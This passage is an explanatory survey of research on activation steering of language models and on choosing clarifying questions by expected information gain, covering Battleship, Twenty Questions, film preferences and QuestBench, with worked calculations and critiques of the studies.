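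One difficulty with changing activations is finding the right strength. Fan, Cheng and colleagues (*When is Your LLM Steerable?*, 2026) generated 1.4 million steered answers from three models with roughly 2 to 3 billion parameters. They used 50 prompts and 150 concepts, which ranged from using emojis to asking at least one clarifying question. A language model classified the answers as under-steered, successful or over-steered. For example, if the prompt is "What is machine learning?" and the concept is emojis, an under-steered model gives an ordinary definition without emojis, and an over-steered one writes only emojis.

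As the steering strength rose, the success rate first climbed and then fell. The overall rate was between 11% and 23%, depending on the model and the method. Those figures include strengths that were bound to be too low or too high, so careful tuning would do better. But no single strength worked well across all concepts and prompts, and some concepts went from under-steered to over-steered within a narrow range of strengths. On two of the models, directions from a trained classifier also needed strengths about 20 times larger than directions computed as differences of averages.

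Surface features such as emojis and capital letters were the hardest to steer by changing activations, with success rates of 7% to 15%. Prompts seem to work much better for such features. Even the weakest model in Geng and colleagues' test met most simple constraints when each was given alone, though it was larger than the models whose activations were changed.

Fan and colleagues also found that the activations at the first few tokens partly predict the outcome. On concepts it had not seen in training, their classifier scored about 0.7 on a measure where 1 means perfect identification of all three outcomes. It identified 87% to 93% of over-steered answers but misclassified 20% to 37% of successes as under-steered. When they used it to choose which strengths to try, the search reached about 98% of the success rate of an exhaustive search while generating 11% as much text. Tuning still requires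 finding the right strength for each combination of prompt and concept.

Even at a usable strength, a direction changes more than the behaviour it targets. Ong and colleagues measured this for 67 behaviours in three open models with 4 to 12 billion parameters. For 15 to 20 of the behaviours, depending on the model, they found no direction that reliably changed the behaviour. Steering one of the remaining behaviours significantly changed 22 to 33 others on average. The typical significant change was 0.20 to 0.25 points on a 1-to-4 scale, whereas random directions moved scores by about 0.007.

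A single pattern, in which answers became either more elaborate or more terse, accounted for about 64% of the variation in the effects of steering, compared with 9% to 10% of the variation in unsteered answers. Steering therefore seems to tie behaviours together more closely than they are in the model's normal writing. Some of this connection is hard to call a fault, since a more thorough answer naturally explains more.

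Two behaviours can also affect each other in opposite ways. Steering Gemma-3-4B towards thoroughness made it disclose uncertainty more often, but steering it towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. A common way to predict side effects is to measure how similar two directions are, but this cannot predict opposite effects like these because the similarity is the same in either order. The best similarity measure explained at most 23% of the variation in side effects. So a direction unlike the one for refusal may still weaken a model's refusals.

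Ong and colleagues instead use only unsteered text to estimate how a direction will carry through the later layers. Their method flags likely side effects and correctly predicts whether the behaviour will increase or decrease in 68% to 78% of them, so a developer would still have to test the steered model.

The experiment didn't test prompts, so it doesn't show whether prompting or changing activations has fewer side effects. Prompts can have side effects too. For example, a request for harder text also made the text more formal.

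### Limits of the comparison and uses for internal methods

The direct comparisons all used models from one family, with at most 9 billion parameters. AxBench suggests that prompting's lead grows with model size, but two sizes are too few to establish a trend. The targets were short descriptions of a concept that didn't specify how much of it to express, so these tests didn't measure the finer control that Chang and colleagues' rewriting test required.

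The scores are also noisy. Yang and colleagues report that when five people rated AxBench answers, their ratings correlated at only 0.57 with one another, and the language model judge agreed with them about equally well (0.58). Jørgensen and Hansen found answers that matched the target concept but received a zero for it.

A more basic limit of internal steering is that it requires control over a model's activations. The companies behind GPT, Claude and Gemini could use it themselves, but they don't give their customers that control.

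Where access is available, the main advantage of internal methods is that a user can adjust their strength in small steps by changing a number, while models respond only loosely to degrees stated in a prompt. Yang and colleagues also say that internal methods can make a model express a concept more strongly than prompting does. This was clear on the 2B model, but on the 9B model the crude fixed prompt increased expression of the concept slightly more than A-PSR did at its chosen strength.

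Directions also work well for detecting concepts in text. In AxBench, a difference of averages scored 0.942 at telling whether a passage contained a concept, slightly above a prompted model's 0.929, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. But detecting concepts well doesn't make a direction good at steering. A trained classifier's direction scored 0.940 at detection, but only 0.10 out of 2 when Wu and colleagues used it to make the model write about the concepts.

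## Questions in the game of Battleship

When a prompt leaves something out, a model can ask a clarifying question. Such questions are easy to score in board games, because a computer can calculate their expected information gain (EIG) from the rules. Grand, Pepe and colleagues (2025) did this for a version of Battleship in *Shoot First, Ask Questions Later?*, and presented the results in April 2026 at ICLR, a large machine learning conference.

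### Captain and Spotter

In Collaborative Battleship, two players work together to find four ships on a grid of 64 tiles. Each ship is 2 to 5 tiles long and lies horizontally or vertically. The Captain sees only the tiles revealed so far and, on each turn, either fires at a tile or asks a question in ordinary words. The Spotter sees the whole board but may answer only yes or no, so the Captain can't just ask for the ships' coordinates. The Captain has 40 shots and 15 questions, and a question doesn't use up a shot.

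The researchers recruited 42 people online and put them in pairs. Each pair played six games, swapping roles between games, for a total of 126. Players earned a 20-cent bonus for each hit and lost 10 cents from their bonus for each miss.

Llama-4-Scout, GPT-4o and GPT-5 then played Captain. Llama-4-Scout is a small model, GPT-4o is a larger one, and GPT-5 reasons at length before it answers. Each version of a Captain played 54 games, three on each of the same 18 boards. GPT-5 also played Spotter in all these games, so that differences in the results would come from the Captain.

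### Scoring a question

To score a question such as "Does row F contain any part of a ship?", a language model first translates it into a short program that takes a complete board and returns yes or no. About a billion boards are possible, too many to check them all, so the researchers run the program on a weighted sample of boards that fit the revealed tiles. If the program returns yes for boards that hold a quarter of the total weight, then p, the chance that the true answer is yes, is 25%.

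The Spotter may misread the board or the question, so the researchers assume that 10% of answers are wrong:

EIG = H(0.1 + 0.8 × p) − H(0.1)

H(x) is the entropy of a yes/no event with probability x. The Spotter says yes correctly with probability 0.9 × p and by mistake with probability 0.1 × (1 − p), so the total probability of a yes is 0.1 + 0.8 × p. The formula subtracts the uncertainty due to mistakes, 0.469 bits, from the uncertainty about the reply, as with the traveller who gives a wrong reply one time in ten.

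When p is 25%, the Spotter says yes 30% of the time. The entropy of that reply is 0.881 bits, so the gain is 0.881 − 0.469, or about 0.41 bits.

| Chance that the true answer is yes | EIG if answers are always right (bits) | EIG if 10% of answers are wrong (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.00 | 0.531 |
| 25% | 0.81 | 0.41 |
| 10% | 0.47 | 0.21 |
| 0% | 0 | 0 |

For a given set of beliefs, the best question is the one with p closest to 50%, whatever the error rate, so a wrong guess about the rate changes the scores but not the ranking. Using the same rate for every question matters more. Human Spotters answered 92.8% of simple questions correctly but only 81.6% of vague ones, such as "Is red close to green?". At 81.6% accuracy, even a question with p at 50% yields only 0.31 bits, but the formula scores it at 0.53 and so overrates vague questions.

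After each answer, the program multiplies the weight of every board that agrees with the answer by 0.9 and the weight of every other board by 0.1, then rescales the weights to add up to 100%. Suppose four boards are equally likely, and the Spotter's first answer fits only boards 1 and 2. Those two rise to 45% each, and boards 3 and 4 fall to 5% each. If a second answer fits only boards 1 and 3, board 1 rises to 81%, boards 2 and 3 end up at 9% each, and board 4 falls to 1%. An answer never reduces a board's weight to zero, so later answers can correct an earlier mistake.

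### Redundant questions and choosing from ten

Grand and colleagues call a question redundant if its EIG is zero, which happens when the answer is the same for every sampled board. Redundant questions were more common from the two weaker models, making up 18.5% of Llama-4-Scout's questions and 14.6% of GPT-4o's, compared with 2.8% for people and 0.2% for GPT-5.

The count may be too low, because a repeated question isn't necessarily redundant by this definition. If p was 50% and the Spotter said yes, p is now 90%, and the formula gives another 0.21 bits for repeating the question, since the second answer checks the first. That is reasonable if the Spotter's errors are random, but a Spotter who misunderstood the question would probably misunderstand it again.

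The researchers had each model propose up to ten questions, calculated the expected information gain (EIG) of each, and had the Captain ask the one with the highest. Scout's average EIG rose from 0.242 to 0.469 bits, and the share of its questions that were redundant fell to 0.2%. GPT-4o improved from 0.296 to 0.476 bits, and GPT-5 from 0.470 to 0.499. The weaker models could therefore produce good questions, but often not on the first attempt.

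The paper reports the gain of 0.227 bits together with 94.2% of the 0.531-bit ceiling, but the two figures can't come from the same model. Scout, which had the largest gain, reached 88% of the ceiling, while GPT-5 reached about 94%.

### Better questions without better shots

Grand and colleagues measure play with a targeting score, which combines precision (the share of shots that hit) and recall (the share of ship tiles hit):

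score = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

A Captain who hits all 13 ship tiles in 26 shots has a precision of 0.5 and a recall of 1, which gives a score of 0.67.

A program can choose the shot as well as the question, by firing at the tile most likely to contain a ship according to the weighted boards. It can also decide whether to ask or fire. The table shows the results of adding these calculations to the models.

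| Captain | Average EIG (bits) | Questions per game | Targeting score |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.351 | 8.2 | 0.615 |
| Program that asks nothing | – | 0 | 0.614 |
| Llama-4-Scout alone | 0.242 | 14.9 | 0.367 |
| Scout, chosen questions | 0.469 | 14.8 | 0.393 |
| Scout, computed shots | 0.266 | 14.3 | 0.685 |
| Scout, both | 0.479 | 13.9 | 0.741 |
| Scout, both and computed decisions | 0.490 | 15.0 | 0.764 |
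| GPT-4o alone | 0.296 | 14.1 | 0.450 |
| GPT-4o, chosen questions | 0.476 | 14.3 | 0.471 |
| GPT-4o, computed shots | 0.348 | 12.0 | 0.727 |
| GPT-4o, both | 0.501 | 11.6 | 0.753 |
| GPT-4o, both and computed decisions | 0.513 | 15.0 | 0.782 |
| GPT-5 alone | 0.470 | 8.0 | 0.716 |
| GPT-5, both | 0.499 | 7.2 | 0.722 |

Better questions alone raised Scout's score by only 0.026 and GPT-4o's by 0.021. With this help, Scout's questions were as informative as GPT-5's own, yet Scout scored 0.393 and GPT-5 scored 0.716. Scout was getting the information but not using it to aim. When the program chose the shots, Scout's score rose from 0.367 to 0.685 even though its questions were still poor. That is about four-fifths of the total improvement to 0.764. (The paper's abstract gives smaller total gains, which match the versions without computed decisions.)

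A program that asks no questions and aims using only earlier hits and misses scored almost exactly the same as people. One reason is that fifteen questions yield at most about 8 bits of information, whereas singling out one board among a billion would take 30. Shots also reveal where ships are and aren't, so a Captain who misinterprets them can lose more information than good questions gain.

Questions still helped Captains that could use the answers. With computed shots, Scout scored 0.614 without questions, 0.685 with its own questions and 0.741 with chosen ones. Choosing better questions raised the score by 0.056 here, about twice the gain when Scout chose its own shots. For GPT-4o, the gain was only slightly larger with computed shots than without them.

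Another possible reason for the small effect of better questions is that EIG measures information about the whole board, including details that don't help with the next shot. One player asked whether the orange ship was vertical. The question had an EIG of 0.52 bits, close to the maximum, but the answer might not have changed the best tile to fire at.

In *Do People Ask Good Questions?*, Rothe, Lake and Gureckis (2018) made the same distinction in an earlier version of the game, where players had to fill in the hidden tiles. Asking how many tiles the ships occupy has a high EIG because every answer rules out many boards, but it would prevent few mistakes in filling in the tiles.

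Grand and colleagues didn't test a Captain that chose questions by their expected effect on the next shot, so it isn't clear how much that would have helped. But the difference between how informative a question is and how useful it is can't explain most of Scout's poor play, because the program aimed far better than Scout did using the answers to Scout's own questions.

### When to ask and when to fire

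The decision rule does account for a question's usefulness. The player takes the question with the highest expected information gain, finds the best tile to fire at after each possible answer, and averages the chances of a hit. The player then multiplies that average by 0.95, a small penalty for delay, and asks the question only if the result exceeds the current best chance of a hit.

If the best tile has a 40% chance of a hit and a question would raise that to 50%, the discounted figure is 47.5%, which is still above 40%, so the Captain asks. If the question would raise it only to 42%, the discounted figure is 39.9%, so the Captain fires. The rule calculates the value of information for a single shot and ignores any benefit to later shots.

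Scout tended to ask all its questions at the start of the game when it played without the rule. With the rule, it still asked about 15 questions but spread them out, and its score rose from 0.741 to 0.764. GPT-4o's score rose from 0.753 to 0.782.

Grand and colleagues point out that people and GPT-5, the stronger players, asked only about eight questions per game. But asking fewer questions doesn't seem to have made them strong, since the highest-scoring Captains used nearly all 15 questions. Among the 21 human pairs, those that asked more tended to score higher (rank correlation 0.68), though keen players may both ask more and aim more carefully.

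When the program chose both questions and shots, GPT-5 scored slightly lower than Scout, perhaps because it asked about half as many questions. The researchers did not test the decision rule with GPT-5 because of the cost. The game doesn't penalize questions up to the limit, so it doesn't test whether a model can judge when an answer is worth the interruption.

The researchers also compared Captains on the same boards, where the winner was the one that sank all the ships in fewer shots. Scout alone beat people 8% of the time and never beat GPT-5. With all three calculations, it beat people 82% of the time and GPT-5 67% of the time. Its 54 games cost $1.44, compared with $143.83 for GPT-5 alone.

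The price difference may not reflect the full price of Scout's games, because the figures appear to cover only the Captain's own text, and GPT-5 answered the questions in Scout's games too. Scout's wins were also largely due to the researchers' program. Scout supplied the candidate questions, but the program chose among them, picked every shot and decided when to ask.

### Guess Who?

Grand and colleagues repeated the experiment with *Guess Who?*, in which a player must identify one of 100 characters from features such as hair colour and glasses. The player asks eight yes/no questions and then makes a single guess. Each version played 60 games, again with GPT-5 answering.

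| Version | Llama-4-Scout, correct guesses | GPT-4o, correct guesses |
|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 30.0% | 61.7% |
| Chosen questions | 45.0% | 72.9% |
| Computed guess | 55.0% | 66.7% |
| Both | 72.4% | 90.0% |

Better questions alone raised the success rate by 15 percentage points for Scout and 11 for GPT-4o. With 60 games per version, either gain could be partly due to chance, but the combined gains of 42 and 28 points are too large for that. Questions probably matter more here because the player has no other source of information. EIG also fits the task better, as it does in other guessing games.

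Redundant questions almost disappeared, even without help. Scout asked them 0.6% of the time and GPT-4o never did. Their redundant questions in Battleship therefore probably came from difficulty reading the grid rather than a general inability to avoid such questions. *Loose LIPS Sink Ships*, an earlier study by the same group (Grand, Pepe and colleagues, 2024), supports this explanation. It found that GPT-4 asked no better questions with a picture of the board than without one.

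### People don't ask the best questions either

People's questions averaged 0.351 bits, about two-thirds of the maximum possible. They were better than those from Scout or GPT-4o without help but much worse than GPT-5's. Some people asked poor questions, such as one about the bottom left corner worth 0.12 bits.

The 2024 study used questions from 40 people who could ask anything with a one-word answer about a partly revealed board. Such questions can yield more than 1 bit because they can have more than two possible answers. People's questions averaged 1.27 bits, the best yielded 3.61, and 97% yielded some information. GPT-4's questions averaged 0.77 bits when its prompt included examples from people, and only 59% yielded any information. Choosing the best of ten questions raised GPT-4 above the human average.

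People seem to be better at recognising good questions than at thinking of them. In the experiments by Rothe and colleagues, participants rarely came up with the best question, but they strongly preferred the best one when they judged questions that other people had written. Proposing ten questions and then calculating which is best also separates thinking of questions from judging them.

People also care about how easy a question is to answer, so a low EIG isn't always a sign of poor judgment. *Question Asking as Program Generation* (2017) models which Battleship questions people ask, with EIG as one of several features, and notes that people generally prefer concise questions.

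The expected information gain (EIG) calculation does not favor simple questions. For GPT-4o, it selected a question about whether any part of a ship was in "tiles D1, D2, D3, E7, or H1", with an EIG of 0.51 bits. GPT-5 can check five scattered tiles reliably, but a person is more likely to make a mistake. If the formula used a higher error rate for complicated questions, this one might score lower than a simpler question with a less even split between yes and no.

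### Understanding questions and answers

A question is only useful if the Spotter understands it. Grand and colleagues had 15 models answer 931 questions from the human games. Experts had agreed on the correct answers, which people had given 92.5% of the time. When the models reasoned step by step and wrote a program to work out the answer, their accuracy rose by an average of 14.7 percentage points. GPT-4o mini improved from 53% to 83%, but GPT-5, o3 and o4-mini, which were already about as accurate as people, changed by less than 2 points.

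About 41% of the questions were vague or ambiguous, or depended on earlier turns. For example, "Is it longer than 3 tiles?" makes sense only if the Spotter knows which ship the Captain means. People were almost as accurate on these questions (91.9%) as on simple ones. When GPT-4o answered directly, its accuracy fell from 72.8% on simple questions to 60.4% on these. The most accurate model was Claude Sonnet 4 using a program, at 90.0%.

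A program can fail to match the question it is meant to represent, as happens in two of the seven examples printed in the paper. One should look for an undiscovered ship in row E but checks column 5. The other should check whether a ship is in row C or E but checks only whether any horizontal ship remains to be found. If the same thing happens when the program scores a Captain's question, the EIG is calculated for a different question from the one the Spotter will hear.

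People sometimes deliberately answer something other than the literal question. One Captain asked whether the orange ship was vertical, and the Spotter said yes although it wasn't. The false answer led the Captain to fire at a tile that contained part of the green ship. In MIT News' *Teaching AI agents to ask better questions by playing "Battleship"* (2026), Robert Hawkins, a linguist not involved in the study, says the real bottleneck is the "pragmatic reasoning" agents need to make the most of answers.

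### Newer models and other problems

No one appears to have published results on Collaborative Battleship for models newer than GPT-5. Valerio Pepe, one of the study's two lead researchers, told MIT News that expert players are still hard for any model to beat, but the published study had no separate group of experts. GPT-5's questions reached 88% of the EIG ceiling, so a newer model could improve more by asking more often or making better use of the answers it gets than by asking better questions.

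A related test from January 2026, *Do Reasoning Models Ask Better Questions?*, measured the information gain of yes/no questions in a city-guessing game. Among the open models it tested, those with stronger reasoning asked more informative questions, especially early in the game.

Applying the method outside games is hard because it needs a program that can generate every kind of possible situation. Grand and colleagues could write one by hand for Battleship, and they suggest models might learn to build such programs for other problems. Scientific American's *Scientists make AI play Battleship to help it do science better* notes that researchers can't read chemical and biological samples as clearly as a game board. In the same article, Yuanqi Du, who works on AI for chemistry and was not involved in the study, says understanding the whole space of hypotheses is the hardest part.

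## Twenty Questions and film preferences

Expected information gain (EIG) can be calculated in Battleship because the rules determine which boards are possible. No such rules determine which celebrity someone might be thinking of, so *BED-LLM* (Choudhury, Williamson and colleagues, 2025) has the language model propose possible celebrities and estimate, for each one, how likely the answer to a question is to be "yes".

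The name combines LLM (large language model) with Bayesian experimental design, the branch of statistics that EIG comes from. Choudhury and colleagues tested the method on Twenty Questions, where a player has 20 yes/no questions to identify a hidden target, and on finding out which films a user would like.

### From one answer to the next question

At the start of a game, the model knows only that the target is an animal, a celebrity or a thing. On each turn it first writes a list of hypotheses, which are possible targets that fit the answers so far. The program is designed to collect at least 15 hypotheses, and the model is prompted to vary them.

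The program then filters the list. For each hypothesis and each earlier question, the model estimates the probability of the answer the player received. If any of these probabilities is below 20%, the program discards the hypothesis. Hypotheses from the previous turn stay on the list if they also fit the latest answer. If too few hypotheses remain, the model writes more, for up to three rounds. Every surviving hypothesis gets the same weight.

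Filtering is necessary because models often propose targets that contradict the conversation. In one game, earlier answers had established that the target was a man associated with civil rights, but GPT-4o mini's list of 15 people still included Angela Davis and Rosa Parks, whom the filter removed.

Next, the model receives the surviving hypotheses and proposes 15 questions that should divide them into roughly equal groups. The program estimates the EIG of each question and asks the one with the highest. After the reply, the process starts again. Once only one hypothesis is left, the program asks directly whether it is the target, and a wrong guess uses up one of the 20 questions.

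### Estimating EIG from answer probabilities

To score a question, the model estimates the probability of "yes" for each hypothesis. The program averages these probabilities and calculates:

EIG = entropy of the average answer − average entropy of the answer for each hypothesis

This is the second of the two equivalent forms of EIG, the one that measures uncertainty about the reply. Choudhury and colleagues illustrate the calculation with a game whose target is a man born in the 20th century. The hypotheses include Barack Obama, Steve Irwin, Hugh Laurie, Banksy and Elvis Presley. The paper's figures, in bits, are made up for the example.

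| Question | Uncertainty now | Uncertainty for a known person | EIG |
|---|---|---|---|
| European? | 0.97 | 0.17 | 0.80 |
| An artist? | 0.56 | 0.41 | 0.15 |
| Prefers thrash metal to death metal? | 0.89 | 0.88 | 0.01 |
| Born in the 19th century? | about 0 | about 0 | about 0 |
| Born in Antarctica? | about 0 | about 0 | about 0 |

The first row would result if, for example, the model gave "European?" a 97.5% chance of a yes for Laurie and Banksy, who are British, and a 2.5% chance for the other three. The average chance of a yes is then 40.5%, which has an entropy of 0.97 bits. For any one of the five, the answer is nearly certain, with an entropy of 0.17 bits. The question therefore gains about 0.80 bits.

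For the question about metal, suppose the model gives a 26% chance of a yes for three of the men and 38% for the other two. The average is about 31%, which has an entropy of 0.89 bits, so the reply is nearly as hard to predict as before. But it would be almost as hard to predict if the player knew the target was Elvis Presley, because hardly anyone knows which kind of metal he would have preferred. Averaged over the five men, 0.88 bits of entropy would remain if the player knew the target, so the reply is expected to give only 0.01 bits of information about who the target is.

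The two forms are equivalent in probability theory, but not with language models. A model that first picks a person and then an answer produces different combinations from one that first picks an answer and then a person who fits it. Choudhury and colleagues argue for measuring uncertainty wherever there are fewer possibilities. A model can give a usable probability for "yes", but its probabilities for thousands of names are much less reliable.

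### Why an even split can mislead

Earlier methods kept only the first term. *Active Task Disambiguation with LLMs* (Kobalczyk, Astorga and colleagues, 2025) also had a model propose possible solutions and questions, but assumed that each solution determines the answer to each question. The second term is then always zero, and the best yes/no question splits the solutions in half.

This assumption suits their main practical use, writing programs. If a user asks for a function that searches a list for an item, one candidate program might return the item's position and another only true or false. A question about what the function should return has a definite answer for each program, and a computer can check some answers by running the program.

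It works badly for Presley's taste in metal. The model must answer for each person, even if it is only guessing. If it guesses yes for two people and no for three, the question scores 0.97 bits, the same as "European?". Kobalczyk and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that people may answer wrongly or not know the answer, but leave this out for simplicity.

The same problem arises when learning about a user's taste in films. Choudhury and colleagues give the example of asking for the user's favourite ice cream flavour. The reply is very hard to predict, so it has high entropy, but it reveals nothing about films. BED-LLM estimates the uncertainty separately for each question, whereas the Battleship formula assumed one error rate for all of them. This takes almost no extra computation, since both terms use the same answer probabilities.

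### Success in Twenty Questions

Choudhury and colleagues tested six models: GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, two sizes of Llama 3, Mistral Large and Qwen2.5-72B. Each played 100 games guessing animals, 100 guessing celebrities and 100 guessing things, which ranged from everyday objects to mythical creatures. The models never saw the lists of targets. A second copy of the same model answered the questions, seeing only the target and one question at a time.

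The table compares BED-LLM with two simpler ways of prompting and with versions of BED-LLM that each change one part of the method. The last three columns are averages over the six models, calculated from the paper's results.

| Method | GPT-4o, animals | Animals | Celebrities | Things |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BED-LLM | 93% | 85.5% | 74.3% | 52.3% |
| Simple prompt | 45% | 35.8% | 28.2% | 27.0% |
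| Prompt with written reasoning | 62% | 43.7% | 41.2% | 33.7% |
| Model picks from the candidate questions | 70% | 50.2% | 35.3% | 30.2% |
| Even split, assuming certain answers | 83% | 74.5% | 52.2% | 39.7% |
| First term of the formula only | 88% | 76.2% | 54.7% | 42.0% |
| Uncertainty measured over targets | 70% | 60.5% | 38.7% | 27.5% |
| No filtering | 25% | 33.3% | 29.3% | 17.8% |

The paper reports that BED-LLM's average gain over a simple prompt is 37.4 percentage points, but averaging the 18 combinations of model and target set in its results table gives 40.4 points. The success rate more than doubled in ten of the 18 combinations. Each percentage comes from 100 games and has a standard error of up to 5 points, so the difference between GPT-4o's 93% and 88% on animals could be due to chance. But BED-LLM had the highest score in all 18 combinations, which is unlikely to be chance.

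The clearest test of the calculation is to compare it with letting the model pick its own question. In both versions, the model lists hypotheses, the program filters them and the model proposes questions. They differ only in whether the model judges which question is best or the program calculates it. On animals, calculating raised GPT-4o's success by 23 points and the six-model average by 35. GPT-4o seems to have judged questions better than most of the other models, but its choices were still much less effective than the formula's.

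Leaving out the second term of the formula lowered scores by 9 points on animals, 20 on celebrities and 10 on things. The drop may be largest for celebrities because a model can't be sure of the answers to many questions about a person's life or tastes. Even so, most of the improvement over a simple prompt came from the explicit list of hypotheses, the filter and the calculated choice of question, all of which the even-split version also has. Choudhury and colleagues built that version themselves with their own filter, and it scored much higher than Kobalczyk and colleagues had reported.

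Without filtering, the method did slightly worse on average than a simple prompt. Careful calculation evidently doesn't help when the candidates are wrong. The program also takes the model's final guess from the filtered list, so part of BED-LLM's lead over simple prompting may come from better guesses rather than better questions. Filtering can't explain its lead over the even-split version or the version where the model chooses the question itself, since both use the same filter.

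The researchers also tried including the conversation in the prompt when the model estimated answer probabilities. In principle the conversation is irrelevant then, because the model already has a particular target to consider. Including it lowered success in 13 of 15 combinations, and the average change across all 15 was a drop of 4.5 points.

BED-LLM takes longer than prompting. Qwen2.5-72B took 26 minutes to play 100 games about animals with a simple prompt, 45 minutes when it picked from the candidates, and about two and a half hours with BED-LLM. Measuring uncertainty over targets instead of answers took more than 41 hours and worked less well.

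### A different model answers

When the same model asks and answers the questions, BED-LLM has an advantage it wouldn't have with a real user, because the model is predicting its own replies. Choudhury and colleagues therefore also tested it with one model asking and a different one answering, and BED-LLM still did better than the methods they compared it with.

No people took part, so it's unclear how well the method would work with them. Two language models have learned from much of the same text and may agree about whether a gharial (a kind of crocodile) lives in rivers, but a person may not know or may misread the question.

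### Which films would this user like?

For the film test, Choudhury and colleagues started with ratings by 200 real users from MovieLens, a film recommendation service. OpenAI's o3 turned each user's ratings into a paragraph about that person's taste, without naming any films. A model then answered questions as that user. The questioner could ask five multiple-choice questions, each with four options plus "none of the above".

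The hypotheses were also paragraphs about a person's taste. The program aimed for at least five hypotheses per turn and compared eight questions. This time the model did not see the hypotheses when it proposed questions, because a question can easily divide five paragraphs without revealing much about the user.

After each reply, the questioner recommended ten films, and the answering model rated from 1 to 5 how well each one suited the profile. BED-LLM's recommendations received higher average ratings than those from simple prompting, most clearly when the two models came from different families. Simple prompting was more competitive here than in Twenty Questions. Choosing questions by the first term alone did not improve on simple prompting, as the ice cream example suggests.

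The film test is weaker evidence than the guessing game because the model that simulated the user also judged the recommendations. The researchers used real people's ratings only to write the profiles, not to check whether those people had liked the recommended films.

EIG also fits the film test less well than it fits a guessing game, because a recommender doesn't need to know a user's whole taste. Learning whether she prefers French or Italian dramas may give a lot of information about her taste without changing which ten films are recommended.

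When a user asks for a program, Choudhury and colleagues suggest measuring uncertainty about the program's output rather than its code, because many different programs may do the same job. By the same reasoning, a film assistant might do better to measure uncertainty about which films the user would enjoy, though they didn't test this.

### When the hypotheses are wrong

BED-LLM's main weakness is that it can only compare hypotheses the model generates, and by default a model generates too few. When the researchers asked a model 200 times for a person who fitted two earlier answers, most replies named the same few people, with Vincent van Gogh among the most frequent. Using these frequencies as probabilities would make the model look far more certain than it should be. Having the model write one varied list and weighting every name equally reduces this overconfidence, but can't add a name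 the model never produces.

Leaving the target off the list of hypotheses also distorts the scores. Suppose every hypothesis is a mammal but the target is a lizard. "Is it a mammal?" then has an EIG of zero because the reply is the same for every hypothesis, even though the reply "no" would show that the whole list is wrong.

In *Amortizing Sequential Experimental Design in Reasoning LLMs*, Kriz, Berthon and colleagues (2026) showed how much such a gap can hurt performance. They trained models to ask questions with a high EIG, calculated over a fixed list of animals. A model trained with 100 varied animals later identified 41.3% of the animals in a test, while one trained with 100 mammals identified 16.7%. The model trained with mammals did worse even when the target was a mammal. The effect could be smaller for BED-LLM, which makes a new list on every turn, so a gap in one list needn't last.

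The filter can also discard the correct target. Suppose the target is an orca and the answering model replies that it's a whale. If the questioner assigns that reply only a 10% probability if the target is an orca, the filter removes the orca every time the model proposes it. The Battleship program avoids this problem because it never rules out a board completely.

Generating more hypotheses might not help. In one position from a game about celebrities, ranking five questions with ten hypotheses gave the same order as ranking them with 85, which is good evidence that a short list is enough for a stable ranking there. But if a model's first ten hypotheses all share a gap, the next 75 may share it too.

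### Looking further than one question

BED-LLM picks the question that should reveal the most immediately, even if another would lead to better follow-up questions. Kriz and colleagues tested how often this matters by having GPT-5 propose four questions at various points in games about animals, then simulating how each game might continue. Early in the game, the question with the highest immediate gain was also the best over the next two to five questions only about 20% to 40% of the time. After eight to ten questions, this rose to 60% to 70%.

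Choosing the first question for its gain over two questions, rather than its immediate gain, made little practical difference. It left about 26 animals after two questions instead of 28.

In other problems, looking only one question ahead can work poorly. Kriz and colleagues built an artificial diagnosis task with 32 diseases and 24 medical tests, only eight of which work for a given patient. A further test shows which eight. Its immediate EIG is zero because it gives no information about the disease, but it keeps the model from wasting later tests. A small model trained to maximise immediate EIG chose tests that identified the disease after five tests in 30% of cases, compared with 75% for a model that also took the next test into account. The researchers trained each model only once and designed the task to make this difference visible.

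### Newer reasoning models

All six models in the BED-LLM experiments date from 2024, and the strongest models of 2026 are far more capable. No one appears to have published a test of BED-LLM on them. A weak model has more to gain from outside help than one that already asks good questions, as GPT-5 did in Battleship, so the gain of about 40 points may not hold for newer models.

In the closest test, Kriz and colleagues ran BED-LLM on a small version of Google's Gemma 4, a model that can reason at length before it answers. BED-LLM did only modestly better than the same model with reasoning switched on. On some of the four subjects (animals, plants, celebrities and countries), it did worse than the model with reasoning switched off. A game took about 40 minutes with BED-LLM, compared with 39 seconds for a model they had trained to ask informative questions.

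Kriz and colleagues suggest that the small model may be poor at listing possible targets and estimating the answers. But Llama-3.1-8B is also small, and in the original experiments BED-LLM raised its success on animals from 8% to 63%. The difference in results may partly depend on how each group set up the method. Kriz and colleagues were also comparing BED-LLM with their own rival method, so an independent test on several current models would be more convincing.

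Reasoning by itself lowered Gemma 4's success on all four subjects, but written reasoning never lowered the success of the six older models and raised their average from 30% to about 40%. *Do Reasoning Models Ask Better Questions?* found a more favourable result for reasoning, but it compared different models, and a model that reasons better may also know more about cities.

In *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested newer models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash, on Twenty Questions without BED-LLM. They scored the models' questions by EIG over a pool of possible targets. Human judges preferred the higher-scoring question in 76.5% of 200 pairs, so the scores seem to reflect what people consider a good question.

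Models that asked more informative questions generally identified more targets. Their early questions ruled out most candidates, but their later questions often failed to distinguish between the similar candidates that remained. *AFFORDANCE20Q* (2026) found a sharper decline in a game where models ask about an object's material, shape, size and surface to work out its possible uses. The information gained per question fell sharply after the fifth question, then gradually approached zero, even though the models kept asking about different properties. A program that calculates EIG could be most useful at this stage, if the model can still propose a question that separates the last few candidates.

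Huang and colleagues also found that models whose questions were about equally informative could differ considerably in how often they identified the target. To see why, they gave several models the same completed conversation and asked each to name the target. Stronger models succeeded more often, so some failures came from misusing the answers rather than from asking poor questions.

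## Reasoning problems with one missing fact

Li and colleagues built QuestBench from logic, planning and arithmetic problems that each lack at most one fact, so a program can work out which questions would make a problem solvable. Unlike EIG in Twenty Questions, this method doesn't depend on a model's own estimates of possible targets and answers. The tested model sees the problem and a list of questions and has to pick a correct one.

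Scoring the clarifying question matters because a model can often guess the final answer. Huang and colleagues gave a 30-billion-parameter version of Qwen3 the multiple-choice cases from MediQ, a medical test, with most of the patient's details left out. It still chose the right option in 58% to 69% of cases without asking anything, compared with 86% to 91% when it had all the details.

### Variables, constraints and a target

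Each problem consists of variables, the values they can take, constraints that relate them, the values already known and a target. In the example of Janet's eggs, x₀ is the number she had, x₁ is the number she ate and y is the number she has now:

y = x₀ − x₁, x₁ = 1

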